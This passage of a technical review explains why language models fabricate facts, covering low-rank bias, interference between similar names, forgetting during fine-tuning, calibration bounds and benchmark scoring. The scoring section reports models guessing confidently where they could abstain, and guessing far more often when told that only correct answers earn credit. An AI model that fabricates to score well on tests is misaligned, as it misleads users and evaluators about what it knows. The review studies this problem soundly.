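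Ranking the ten candidates (the five facts and the five implications) at random would give a mean rank of 4.5. But a model could easily learn that "codes in" is followed by a programming language, not a country. If it then guessed among the five languages, its mean rank would be 2.0, which is the fairer baseline for these numbers.

Of the 20 results for invented rules, 17 are below 2.0, some only just, and 10 are below 1. A mean rank of 0.19, among the best, implies that the invented answer came first for at least 81% of the untaught people, because each miss adds at least 1 to the total.

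Among the three failures, Mistral's mean rank of 2.10 on the shuffled languages may partly reflect what it learned in pretraining, because a model that put the city's real language first and guessed the order of the other four would have a mean rank of 2.5. Qwen's mean rank was 4.55. The worst possible rank would be 4 if all five languages came ahead of the cities, so Qwen must sometimes have ranked a city above the expected language. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard error of 2.33.

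The researchers tried six learning rates for each model and rule, and reported the one with the best test rank. The table therefore shows how well the models can learn an invented rule under favorable settings, and ordinary fine-tuning may produce weaker associations. Mean rank also doesn't measure how often a model makes false statements, because it covers only the ten candidate answers and leaves out all others, such as "I don't know".

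A second test used 500 real names from PopQA, a collection of factual questions. Huang and colleagues paired ten birthplaces with ten sports at random and taught the models the sport for half of the people. With 20 candidates, guessing among the sports gives a mean rank of 4.5. All five models did better, with mean ranks from 0.68 (Gemma) to 3.30 (Qwen). Llama's result is doubtful because its reported standard error, 4.26, is larger than three runs with a mean rank of 2.29 could produce.

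### A reasonable inference from bad data

The invented rules held without exception in the training data. All four people in the data who were born in Brazil coded in Assembly, and no one born elsewhere did. A statistician who knew only about these people would also guess that the next person born in Brazil codes in Assembly. We can tell the guess is poor only because we already know that country of birth does not determine which programming language someone uses.

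The models had presumably learned that much in pretraining, and a few examples were usually enough to override it. Their earlier knowledge still had some influence, since all five learned the real rule almost perfectly and the invented ones less well. But the models were extending a pattern that their data supported, so these experiments do not show that a preference for low rank leads to errors that a careful learner would avoid.

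A better test would include exceptions, which are common in real text. For example, the model could be taught about four Brazilians, three who code in Assembly and one who codes in Python. In the shared-feature example, the norm affected how much a single exception weakened the rule. Huang and colleagues did not test exceptions, so their results don't show how quickly an invented association fades once the data contradict it.

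The combined model does not solve the problem, because in this task removing the preference for low rank removes the true inferences along with the false ones. The model avoids the false output that Raul codes in Java, but it also fails to infer that Raul speaks French.

### From one layer to larger models

The theorem covers a single linear layer, while language models have dozens of nonlinear ones. Later studies found the same kind of transfer in larger models, but also conditions under which it fails.

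Xu, Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Feature Resemblance*, analyzed a block with trainable attention followed by a linear layer. They proved that when two entities share a property, training can give them almost the same internal representation, so that an attribute learned for one transfers to the other. They note that such an inference may be false, and measure only whether the transfer happens. Their example treats the pika, a small mammal, as a bird with feathers.

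Xu and colleagues also found that the order of training matters. Suppose a model first learns that Raul lives in Paris and that Alice codes in Java, and only later that Alice lives in Paris. In their theory, the model fits all three facts but never connects Raul with Java, because it has already formed separate representations of the two people. When they trained GPT-2, a small transformer, on artificial facts of this kind, it transferred the attribute in 100% of cases if it learned everything together, but in 0.7% if it learned the shared property last. For Qwen-3-8B, a pretrained model they fine-tuned on sentences about everyday things, the figures were 84% and 34%.

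The nuclear-norm theorem describes the end point of training on one fixed dataset, so it does not predict this difference. If the result also holds for ordinary fine-tuning, whether the same set of facts produces an invented association could depend on when each fact appears in training.

Associations also become less reliable as tasks get more complex. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) applied the nuclear-norm result to facts that require two steps, such as linking a person to a city and the city to a country. Models learned a direct link from the first item to the last, provided the training data also included examples mapping each middle item to itself.

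Three 12-layer transformers with modern designs were nearly perfect when each starting item belonged to one such chain, but their accuracy fell steadily as the number of chains rose to nine. Lin and colleagues conclude that the implicit preference alone is not enough for the harder versions, although smaller starting weights or weight decay helped. Real people and papers have many attributes at once, so a task with one city and one language probably exaggerates how reliably an association spreads.

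Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Hallucinations Arise?*, describe a related process in which a model's frequently used multi-step connections collapse into direct shortcuts late in training.

The sharp contrast between separate and combined matrices may not carry over to larger models either. *Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) found that training the key and query matrices separately gives better predictions than training them as one combined matrix whenever the true pattern has low enough rank, which agrees with the theorem. But *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* (2026) reports that the two versions can predict about equally well, even though they distribute attention differently.

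*Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) finds that replacing the two matrices with one is harmless only if the inner dimension is much larger than the model's width. In its analysis, keeping the matrices separate acts like a Frobenius penalty on small singular values and a nuclear-norm penalty on large ones. In language models, the inner dimension of a single attention head is usually much smaller than the width, so the nuclear-norm effect probably applies to them.

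However, merging the output and value matrices in a real language model would probably not remove the preference for low rank. The merged matrix would still sit between other trained matrices, including the token embeddings, which Huang and colleagues held fixed. In their analysis of next-token prediction, Zhao, Behnia and colleagues found that training only the embeddings and the final layer was enough to produce a preference for low nuclear norm.

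### Journals, titles and page numbers

An association between categories can explain some parts of a fabricated reference much better than others. It can explain the journal well, since papers on the same topic often appear in the same one. It can also explain why GPT-4.1 paired a wrong year of *Communications of the ACM* with the correct volume number for that year, because every real article the journal published that year has the same volume number.

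The theorem does not explain how a model invents an exact title or page range. In the task with cities and languages, every possible answer appeared in training, and everyone in a group had the same answer. Papers on the same topic have different titles and start on different pages, so the model has no single answer to copy. Shared associations could make "customer" a likely word in a marketing title, but the theorem does not cover how a model combines such words into a title that nobody wrote.

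The theorem also leaves out abstention, because both versions of the one-layer model have to divide all their probability among cities and languages.

Some evidence suggests that associations make models more confident in their errors on factual questions. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) grouped questions by how often the main names in the question and the answer occur together. As this frequency increased, the models reported more confidence and repeated the same answer more consistently over ten runs, even when it was wrong. In the group with the strongest associations, most methods for detecting false answers did barely better than chance. This fits the prediction that shared attributes produce confident fabrications, but simple co-occurrence counts would predict the same pattern.

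## Interference between facts about similar names

Shared categories can explain why a model puts an invented marketing paper in a marketing journal, but not where it gets a specific birthplace or page number. One possible source is another entity with a similar name. If a model stores facts about both names in the same parameters, a question about one can produce part of the answer for the other. This would be a way for a simple fit to fill gaps from similar cases (the third premise) at the level of individual names.

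### How a linear memory blends its stored answers

A linear associative memory stores pairs of keys and values in a single matrix. For facts about people, a key is a list of numbers that represents a name, and a value is a list of numbers that represents an answer. Suppose every key k has length 1. The simplest memory adds up one pattern per fact:

W = Σ vⱼkⱼᵀ

To answer a question about a name with key k, the memory calculates Wk. The product kⱼᵀk is the overlap between two keys, so

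Wk = Σ (overlap of kⱼ with k) · vⱼ

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* (2025) splits the sum that a memory returns for a stored name into a signal, which is the name's own value, and noise from all the other names. A name the memory never stored has no signal, so the memory returns a blend of other names' values, weighted by their similarity to that name.

Suppose the memory stores the facts that Maria Keller comes from Oslo and Maria Lind comes from Lima. Two names have an overlap of 0.6 if they share a first name or a surname, and 0.2 if they share neither. We then ask where Jonas Keller comes from.

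| Name | Simple sum: Oslo | Simple sum: Lima | Minimum-norm fit: Oslo | Minimum-norm fit: Lima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria Keller (Oslo) | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Maria Lind (Lima) | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Jonas Keller (not stored) | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.75 | −0.25 |

In the simple sum, Maria Keller's answer includes Lima with a strength of 0.6, but Oslo still scores higher. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) notes that a single step of gradient descent on a suitable loss builds this kind of memory. Training from zero weights until the squared error reaches zero instead produces the minimum-norm fit, in which stored names don't interfere with each other.

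The minimum-norm fit still leaks into names it never stored. It treats Jonas Keller's key as a mixture of the stored keys, a times Maria Keller's plus b times Maria Lind's, chosen so that the overlaps come out right:

a + 0.6b = 0.6

0.6a + b = 0.2

The solution is a = 0.75 and b = −0.25. The fit has to rely more on surnames to tell the two Marias apart, and Jonas has the surname paired with Oslo. Oslo's lead over Lima grows from 0.4 in the simple sum to 1, as large as the lead for a stored name. Its lead over a third city would be 0.75.

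The shared-feature example is also an associative memory, but every pair of people in it has the same overlap, so it only reproduces a frequency table. Uneven overlaps can produce a confident fabrication even when the attribute is arbitrary. The effect weakens if a new name resembles many stored names with different cities, because their contributions are spread over those cities.

Recall from the simple sum becomes less reliable as more names are stored. With random keys, the noise relative to the signal grows roughly in proportion to the number of stored names divided by the number of entries in a key. *Factual recall in linear associative memories* (2026) derives a sharp limit on how many facts the best linear memory can hold.

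Other kinds of associative memory settle into one of several stable states instead of returning a blend. *Dense Associative Memory with Epanechnikov Energy* (2025) describes how interference between stored patterns can create extra stable states that resemble combinations of real memories but match none of them. The paper compares these states to hallucinations, and they at least resemble references assembled from real parts.

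In a deep network, which has no single table of keys, the neural tangent kernel plays a role similar to the overlap between keys. For two inputs, the kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the parameters, so it measures how much a small training step on one input changes the output for the other. In *HalluGuard*, Zeng, Lin and colleagues (2026) use the kernel to score how likely an answer is to be false, but the score does not identify which stored name an error came from.

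### Overconfidence about unseen people

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) looked for overconfident answers in an eight-layer transformer with 44 million parameters, not counting embeddings. They trained it on biographies of about 64,000 invented people, each with six attributes, including a birthplace and an employer. Because the attributes are unrelated to the person's name, the best prediction for an unseen person assigns each value a probability equal to its overall frequency. They call the loss of this prediction the no-knowledge baseline.

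The model learned in three phases. It quickly learned how common each value was, which brought its loss down to the baseline. The loss then stayed there for a period that grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The model started to connect individual people with their attributes only after this plateau. During the plateau, the attention layers learned to carry information from the name to the place where the model predicts the attribute. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of one that had finished this phase, the plateau disappeared.

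They also measured the loss on about 16,000 people who were not in the training data. Shortly after the plateau, this loss rose above the baseline, which means the model had become overconfident. Birthplaces, for example, come from a list of 800 cities, so giving each city equal probability results in a loss of log 800, or about 6.7. Putting half the probability on one arbitrary city and spreading the rest evenly raises the average loss to about 7.4.

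The model was still less confident about unseen people than about those it had learned, so its confidence gave some indication of whether it had stored a fact. But the overconfidence appeared at the same time as real knowledge. This timing fits an associative memory, in which facts about one person can affect answers about another only after those facts have been stored. It also means that the model behaved like the frequency table in the shared-feature example only until it began to store facts about individuals.

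The experiment does not show that similar names caused the overconfidence. Zucchet and colleagues built the names from 900 first and middle names and 1,000 surnames, so about one in five unseen people shares two of their three names with someone in the training data. If interference is responsible, the model should be most overconfident about these people, and its wrong answers should often be attributes of the people whose names they nearly share. Zucchet and colleagues do not identify which training individuals influence the answers. They suggest that adding people to a network of fixed size would push the keys closer together and make unseen names harder to recognize, but in their runs, progressively increasing the population barely changed the measured confidence.

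Fine-tuning the model on facts about new people damaged its knowledge of the old ones. Most of the damage occurred within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new people. The attention patterns hardly changed, which suggests that the damage was in the feedforward layers, where each position is processed separately. A small network without attention, trained on 8,192 random keys, behaved in much the same way. Fine-tuning on people who had been rare in the original training data caused no such collapse.

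### New facts and forgotten ones

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) had already found a similar loss in PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model. They tested what the model knew by asking it each question 170 times, using ten different prompts, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned it on mixtures of known and unknown facts.

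The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. The unknown facts did little harm if training stopped after five to ten passes over the data, when the model had learned only a few of them. After 50 passes, a model fine-tuned only on unknown facts correctly answered 56% of the questions it had originally known best, compared with 96% when training stopped early. Across the mixtures, accuracy fell roughly linearly as the model learned more unknown facts.

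The damage extended to other kinds of questions. Learning where unfamiliar places are located can make a model worse at naming the founders of companies. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned a general tendency to give answers that its stored knowledge does not support. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that newly learned answers become more likely even in irrelevant contexts, which also does not depend on similar names.

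Gekhman and colleagues also taught the model to abstain. They replaced the answers to the unknown questions, which made up half the training data, with "I don't know". With early stopping, wrong answers fell from 57% to 22% of all test questions, and correct answers fell from 43% to 36%.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the original experiment with open models and then tested whether interference was responsible. They define a hallucination as a wrong answer to a question that the model answered correctly before fine-tuning. Their results therefore concern forgetting, and are only indirect evidence about how models invent facts they never learned. The two may have a common cause, since in an associative memory both depend on overlapping keys.

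The main model, Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. Its accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When it trained only on known facts, accuracy stayed near 96%. Accuracy fell further, from about 64% to 43%, on facts that the model had answered correctly under some prompts but not others.

Training only the attention layers prevented most of the damage, but the model learned just 1% of the new facts. Training only the feedforward layers gave almost the same results as training the whole model. This agrees with Zucchet and colleagues' evidence that the forgetting happens in the feedforward layers.

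### Name-like places and random identifiers

If interference causes the damage, its severity should depend on what the new names look like, whereas a shortage of capacity or a general habit of unsupported answering should cause similar damage whatever the names. Kaplan and colleagues tested this by teaching the model up to a million invented places and the country each one is in. Some places had names that recombined pieces of real ones, such as Bergadena, from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random identifiers, such as Loc_fcfb46ee.

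The model learned all the new facts, whether the places had realistic names or random identifiers. Learning about a million places with realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but random identifiers never lowered it by more than about 4 points. Replacing the real countries in the answers with invented names or random codes hardly changed either result. The drop in accuracy therefore depended on how similar the places' names were, not on the answers.

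Kaplan and colleagues also tried intermediate cases, replacing one or two pieces of a name with random ones. The table shows the results for 10,000 new facts. Similarity is the average cosine similarity between the model's internal representations of the invented places and of real cities, measured at the last layer before fine-tuning.

| Name of invented place | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on real places |
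|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| One random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Recombined real names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence that similar names interfere, because only the names differed and the damage rose with similarity. Kaplan and colleagues explain it with an associative memory in which each new fact slightly disturbs the scores of the old ones. Many small disturbances partly cancel out, so their combined size grows with the square root of

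number of new facts × average squared overlap

The model forgets a fact when the disturbance exceeds the fact's margin. This explains the order of the rows in the table and why the model forgot more of the facts it had learned less well.

However, the formula fails in another comparison if overlap means the similarity in the table. A million random identifiers with a similarity of 0.45 give 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. Ten thousand recombined names give at most 10,000, since the similarity cannot exceed 1. The identifiers should therefore do more damage, but they cause a loss of about 4 points at most, while the recombined names cause a loss of 10.3. Perhaps much of the 0.45 comes from a component that nearly all inputs share and that has little effect on which country scores highest. The formula would then need a measure of overlap that excludes this component.

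The experiment also tests only one kind of question, which country a place is in, so it does not explain why learning locations would damage knowledge of founders. A general habit of answering without support may contribute to that damage. The results show how many answers the model lost, but not whether the wrong countries came from the most similar new names.

### Limiting changes to outputs or to weights

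If new facts overwrite old ones, one possible remedy is to keep the parameters close to their earlier values. Kaplan and colleagues compared several ways of doing this with self-distillation, which instead limits changes to the model's outputs. For self-distillation, they fine-tuned the model on known facts for one pass and saved a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a penalty whenever its probabilities moved away from the copy's.

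Besides weight decay, they tried L2 anchoring, which penalizes the weights' squared distance from an earlier version. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) puts a larger penalty on changing the weights that seem most important for old facts. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank matrices that add to them. The table shows each method at its best setting.

| Method | Accuracy on held-out known facts | Accuracy on new facts |
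|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 anchoring | 80.9% | 94.9% |
| EWC | 82.6% | 94.8% |
| LoRA | 83.4% | 94.8% |
| Self-distillation | 90.8% | 93.4% |

Self-distillation kept accuracy on old facts within about 2 points of its 93% peak, and the model still learned almost all the new facts. A much stronger EWC penalty raised accuracy on old facts to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44% of the new ones. EWC was at a disadvantage because it normally uses the original training data to estimate which weights matter, and the researchers had to substitute a sample of known facts.

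The two Marias show why limiting the weights works badly. Suppose a memory already holds the fact that Maria Keller comes from Oslo, and we now teach it that Maria Lind comes from Lima, without repeating the first fact. We can compare two changes that both give Lima a score of 1 for Maria Lind:

- Writing Lima along Maria Lind's whole key takes a weight change of size 1, and raises Lima's score for Maria Keller by 0.6.
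- Writing Lima only along the part of the key that does not overlap with Maria Keller's takes a weight change of size 1.25, and leaves Maria Keller's scores as they were.

A penalty on weight changes favors the first option, even though it does more harm, while a penalty on changes to Maria Keller's outputs favors the second. Even without a penalty, gradient descent on the squared error finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights, which is the first option. Implicit regularization therefore causes the interference in this linear memory, and a stronger preference for small weight changes would not remove it.

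Kaplan and colleagues derive the same conclusion in general. The effect of a new fact on an old one is proportional to the overlap between their keys, but the size of the weight change does not depend on that overlap. A penalty on size is therefore the same for harmful and harmless changes of equal size.

Self-distillation does not use the held-out facts either, because it compares outputs only on the training data. But names in the training data overlap with names outside it. If another Maria is in the training data, keeping every city's score fixed for her makes the model less likely to associate Lima with Marias in general. Ordinary training on her correct city is a weaker safeguard, since Lima's score can rise a lot before it comes close to the correct city's.

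Another experiment, with 10,000 name-like places, supports this account. Restricting the output penalty to the 76 tokens to which the saved copy gave the highest probability at each position kept the loss to about 3 points, the same as with the full penalty. Using 76 random tokens left the loss at about 10 points, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Protecting old facts seems to depend on preserving the scores of the plausible competing answers.

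On Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses, self-distillation also reduced the loss of factual accuracy from 7.4 to 1.7 points. That test used only 229 facts.

### Invented names and people who resemble one another

A direct test of the third premise must use names the model never learned. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) created 62,411 nonexistent terms and names of events, places and creative works, mostly by recombining parts of real ones. They kept only those that did not appear in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. When they asked Gemma 3 12B where the "Delta Air train crash" happened, it answered North Tarrytown, New York.

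Models differed widely in how often they fabricated. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 73% of the questions, and Llama 3.1 8B on only 7% of the same questions. The rate also depended on how the question was worded. On a subset of the invented terms, Gemma failed to abstain 33% of the time when asked whether the term existed, but 87% of the time when asked what it meant.

Every model was given the same names, so the names' similarity to real ones cannot by itself explain why one model answers and another abstains. This similarity could still influence which false details a model gives, but counting failures to abstain cannot show that. The invented names are a reasonable substitute for obscure real ones, because models' abstention rates on them correlated strongly with their rates on rare terms (0.78) and only weakly with their rates on common terms (0.31).

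Some errors do look like interference from a better-known name. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (2025) examines a prompt that describes the entrepreneur Elon Ganor. By the model's last layer, the strongest associations included the name "Musk" and general attributes such as founding technology companies. Both the first name and the description could have contributed to these associations, so the example does not isolate the effect of similar names.

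*Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* tested confusion between similar people on a larger scale, using scientists with similar careers instead of similar names. Each of its 2,925 questions gives a description that fits two scientists, plus one fact that rules out one of them. Models from four developers chose the wrong scientist in 2.5% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the error rate was at most 3.4%, so the models mainly had trouble recalling and using the right fact.

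The researchers also asked about the two deciding facts separately. In six of the eight model settings, more than half of the errors occurred even though the model had answered both questions correctly. Interference can therefore affect facts a model has stored, as well as produce answers where it has stored nothing.

The study attributes the errors to specific associations, such as a link between a scientist and an award or institution, rather than to fame alone. The wrong scientist was the more famous one in 61% of all questions, but in only 45% to 57% of the questions that models got wrong. If models worked like a simple memory that adds a pattern every time a fact appears in training, that share would be higher among the errors, because the more famous scientist's facts would be stronger. The study could not measure how often the specific associations appeared in the models' training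 data.

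## Rare facts, calibration and the reward for guessing

Low-rank bias and interference both depend on how a network stores facts. Another explanation of fabrication requires no assumptions about the optimizer or the architecture. On this account, a model has to assign probabilities even to facts it cannot know because the training data leave them out, and developers' tests reward a guess more than "I don't know".

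### Estimating what the training data leave out

Suppose a source produces short documents, each correctly giving one person's birthday. The training data are ten documents drawn at random: three about Ana, two about Ben, two about Carl, and one each about Dora, Emil and Fay. We want to know how likely the next document is to be about someone new.

We can estimate the chance that the next document will contain a new fact by setting aside each document in turn and checking whether the other nine contain the same fact. They do for the facts about Ana, Ben and Carl, but not for those about Dora, Emil and Fay. Three of the ten documents would therefore have contained a new fact, so we estimate the chance at 30%.

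Good–Turing estimation estimates the missing mass, the probability that the next document states a fact absent from the training data. The estimate is the monofact rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data divided by the total number of fact occurrences. The method works however common or rare the individual facts are, and its error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n documents.

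### Why a calibrated model fabricates

In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) turned this estimate into a lower limit on fabrication. The limit depends on calibration, the agreement between a model's probabilities and actual frequencies. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast. For a language model that generates text without a prompt, the relevant frequency is how often a statement occurs in the source. If a calibrated model generates each of a set of statements with a probability of one in a million, all the statements with that probability have an average frequency of one in a million in the source.

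In the example, about 30% of the source's documents are about people outside the training data, so a calibrated model must generate such documents at least about 30% of the time. It has no information about these people's birthdays, so 364 out of 365 of the dates it gives for them will be wrong. A model that only repeated the six known birthdays would never fabricate, but it would give zero probability to statements that make up 30% of the source, so its miscalibration would be 0.3.

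Kalai and Vempala proved that for any training method, with a probability of at least 99%,

fabrication rate ≥ monofact rate − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The last term is 2.2 for the ten documents in the example, so the bound guarantees nothing there, but it is only 0.007 for a million documents. The third term is small only if false statements vastly outnumber true ones. With 364 false dates for each true one, it is 0.82, so this version of the bound is almost useless for birthdays. The bound is better suited to statements with more details, such as posts about who ate what, where and when. If half of such posts appear only once, a calibrated model should fabricate about half of those it generates.

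The bound covers only arbitrary facts, and only rare ones add to the monofact rate. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) gives the publication year of *The Shining*, 1977, as an example of an arbitrary fact, but this fact appears in many texts, so it does not add to the rate.

Kalai and Vempala also constructed a calibrated model that fabricates no more often than the monofact rate, so no general argument can raise the lower bound much. However, the bound sets only a minimum rate of fabrication. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, found that the effects of the monofact rate and miscalibration varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

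Pretraining tends to produce calibration because miscalibration raises the cross-entropy loss. Suppose a model gives a total probability of 60% to a group of statements that make up 70% of the text. Scaling up the group's probabilities would lower the loss, so a model flexible enough to make this change has not finished training. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on a multiple-choice test after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning.

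Miscalibration does not always reduce fabrication, though. Zucchet and colleagues measured overconfidence about unseen people, a form of miscalibration that only moves probability from many wrong answers to a few. This lowers the guaranteed minimum rate of fabrication without reducing the actual rate.

### From generating statements to judging them

Kalai and Vempala generalized the argument with Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang, first in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* and then in a revised version in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). They compare generating true statements with judging whether a given statement is true. In the judging task, half of the statements come from error-free text and the other half are random false ones. Any language model can act as the judge if we count a statement as valid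 when the model's probability for it is above 1 divided by the number of false statements. Then

fabrication rate ≥ 2 × (judging error rate) − (valid statements / false statements) − δ

Here δ is the difference between the total probabilities that the model and the source assign to the statements the judge accepts. It is a weak measure of miscalibration because it uses only one threshold.

The factor of two arises because true and false statements each make up half of the judging task. If there are M false statements, each has a weight of 1/(2M). When the judge wrongly accepts one, the model generates it with a probability above 1/M, more than twice that weight. When the judge wrongly rejects true statements, a calibrated model still has to assign their full frequency, which is twice their weight in the task, to rejected statements, and almost all of those are false.

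Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often. The model has learned 800 of them and spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates for each of the other 200 people. There are 364,000 false statements, so the threshold is 1/364,000. Each learned birthday has a probability of 1/1,000, so the judge accepts it. Each date for the other 200 people has a probability of 1/365,000, so the judge rejects them all, including the 200 true ones. True statements make up half of the judge's task, and it rejects a fifth of them, so its error rate is 10%. The bound is 2 × 10% − 0.3%, or 19.7%, and the model's actual fabrication rate is 19.9%.

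Kalai and colleagues also extended the monofact bound to models that answer questions and may abstain. In their setting, each question has one correct answer, chosen at random, and the training data may contain "I don't know". With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

fabrication rate ≥ monofact rate − 2/(wrong answers per question) − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For birthdays, the second term is only 0.5 percentage points. The third is about 12 points for a million examples and 0.5 for a billion. So if 20% of the birthday examples in a very large dataset appear only once, a base model (one that has only been pretrained) should invent a birthday at least about 20% of the time.

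The proof, in the supplement to the 2026 version, uses the fact that the correct answer to an unseen question has no effect on training. We can therefore treat the answer as if it were drawn at random after training ends, so no optimizer or architecture could have favored it.

Adding "I don't know" to the pretraining text does not solve the problem of fabrication. A calibrated model learns to abstain about as often as the text does, but those abstentions reflect what the writers did not know rather than what the model failed to learn.

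### Tests that give no credit for "I don't know"

Developers train chatbots further after pretraining, partly to reduce fabrication, so calibration alone does not explain why chatbots still guess. Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. A random guess at a stranger's birthday therefore has a higher expected score (1/365) than abstaining.

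In a review of ten popular benchmarks, nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses an AI grader to score answers from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, the grader gives 3 or 4 to an answer that does not help the user, but 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors.

A penalty for wrong answers changes the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses L points and the model is right with probability p, a guess has an expected score of p − (1 − p)L. This is positive only if p is above L/(1 + L), so a penalty of 3 makes guessing worthwhile only above 75% confidence. Some human exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues propose adding them to the main benchmarks and stating them in each question, which the 2026 version calls an open rubric.

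The 2026 version also adds an experiment with 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark. Four models answered each question twice. In the condition with a consistency check, each model then compared its two answers and abstained if they disagreed. The table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published scores with and without a penalty.

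| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

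When the prompt stated the penalty, the check improved the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. The improvement at zero is less impressive because it came from a different procedure, which picked the better of the two answers and never abstained. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better by never answering.

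Tests of two smaller OpenAI models show how much guessing depends on instructions. Without a stated rubric, GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of the questions correctly and 20.8% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong, so it ranks higher on accuracy despite making nearly four times as many errors. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, it got 21.8% right and 76.7% wrong. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, so abstaining had mostly prevented errors.

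This is direct evidence about the fourth premise of the implicit-regularization argument, that the model states its filler as a specific claim instead of abstaining. GPT-5-mini had the same parameters in both conditions, so the solution that training selected cannot explain why the model's share of wrong answers rose from 21% to 77%.

The experiment does not show that benchmark scoring originally caused models to guess. Developers do not always follow the incentive, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although abstaining lowered its accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half of the reference requests from Topaz and colleagues. A direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules. Open rubrics also differ from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be.

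### Where the monofact bound does not apply

Fabrication is not inevitable for every model because, as Kalai and colleagues stress, models can abstain when they are uncertain. A program that looks up a fixed list of answers and otherwise outputs "I don't know" never fabricates, but it is not calibrated to ordinary text.

A model can predict text well and still rarely fabricate. Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise behaves like an ordinary language model. It fabricates less than 1% of the time, yet its loss exceeds the ordinary model's by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document, a small increase for a long text. The guarantee that a model will fabricate therefore comes from calibration, not from low loss.

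Other formal models of language generation lead to different conclusions. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) builds on a framework in which an algorithm receives more and more examples from one language in a known collection. If the collection is countable, some algorithm eventually stops making errors.

Kalai and Vempala also use an unusual definition of truth, in which a statement is true if the source of the training data could produce it and false otherwise. For a model trained on Wikipedia, a correct statement that Wikipedia would never contain counts as a fabrication. The theory assumes that the training data contains no errors. Real text contains many, and a model can repeat them, so Kalai and colleagues expect real models to do worse than the bound.

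Another assumption is that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. This is reasonable for birthdays, but not for the journal a paper appears in, which depends on the paper's topic. Kalai and Vempala also give a weaker bound that allows some unseen statements to be likelier than others. They note that models might fabricate less about people with predictable eating habits. A preference for simple fits could therefore make a model's guesses true more often when similar cases help predict the answer.

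The bound also explains fabricated references poorly. Kalai and Vempala expect few papers to appear only once in the training data, because authors and publishers list them on websites, in CVs and in indexes. Very recent papers are the exception, which fits the high fabrication rates Xu and colleagues found for them. For other references, Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as a possible cause.

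The 2026 version similarly suggests that a neural network may be a poor model for storing titles, compared with a database. The judging argument also covers errors caused by a poor model. A trigram model, for example, predicts each word from only the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", it uses only "out of", so its prediction of "her mind" or "his mind" is the same as if the sentence had begun with "He". If the "She" and "He" versions are equally common, it makes an error at least half the time.

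Niimi's results also suggest that GPT-4.1 stored some references imperfectly, since it garbled many references to papers with far more than one citation. The monofact rate estimates how many facts are missing from the training data and does not count facts that a model saw several times but failed to learn.

### Giving up calibration without abstaining

If calibration forces a model to fabricate, a miscalibrated model might seem to be safe. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, show that this is usually wrong. They define a model's innovation rate as the total probability it gives to statements that are not in its training data. If at most K statements are true and U possible statements are absent from the training data, then with a probability of at least 1 − d,

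fabrication rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − K/(d · U))

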